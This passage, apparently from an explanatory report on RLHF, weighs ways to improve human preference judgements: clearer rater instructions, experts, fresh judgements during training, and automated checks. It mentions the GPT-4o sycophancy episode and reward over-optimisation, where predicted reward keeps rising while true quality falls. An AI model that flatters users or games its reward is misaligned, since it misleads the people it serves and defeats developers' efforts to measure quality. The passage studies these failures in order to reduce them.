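Supporters of direct fitting can reply that getting better judgements is often easier than modelling the flaws in bad ones. Clearer instructions are the easiest way to do this, and they seem to have helped the judges of the Ant robot. The HH-RLHF results also suggest that developers should ask about helpfulness and harmlessness separately and record which question each judge answered. But judges may still read the same word differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" can mean informative to one judge and emotionally supportive to another. If each applies their own meaning consistently, repeating the questions won't reveal the difference.

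Where judges lack knowledge, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends using experts, fact-checking and answers grounded in retrieved documents. It also suggests regular calibration tasks to catch judges whose standards drift. Leike and colleagues go further by proposing AI assistants for judges, but this is still a research programme. The GPT-4o case offers modest support for using experts, since some of OpenAI's testers noticed a problem that the trial with users had not shown. However, they did not identify it as sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases based on testers' impressions like these, even when the metrics look good.

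Another option is to collect fresh judgements during training, as the 2017 method and newer versions of DPO do. Raheja and Pochhi write that as training moves a policy away from the reference model, the predicted reward typically keeps rising while the true quality peaks and then falls. Fresh judgements correct the reward model where it wrongly predicts what people would say. They don't help when people are wrong, because judges biased towards flattery will pick it in every round. For example, the users who tried the new GPT-4o were giving fresh judgements, and they liked it.

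For some tasks, developers can replace the human judge with a check, such as running a program's tests or verifying a proof by computer. Shapira and colleagues argue that if the reward then favours wrong answers, the fault is in the check and the developer can find and fix it, whereas a reward learned from people may favour wrong answers because people do. A check covers only what someone has managed to specify, so a program can pass all its tests and still be badly written. Ghafouri and colleagues say that developers still rely on human preferences for safety training and personalisation, where they have no such check for whether an answer is too harsh or a request too dangerous.
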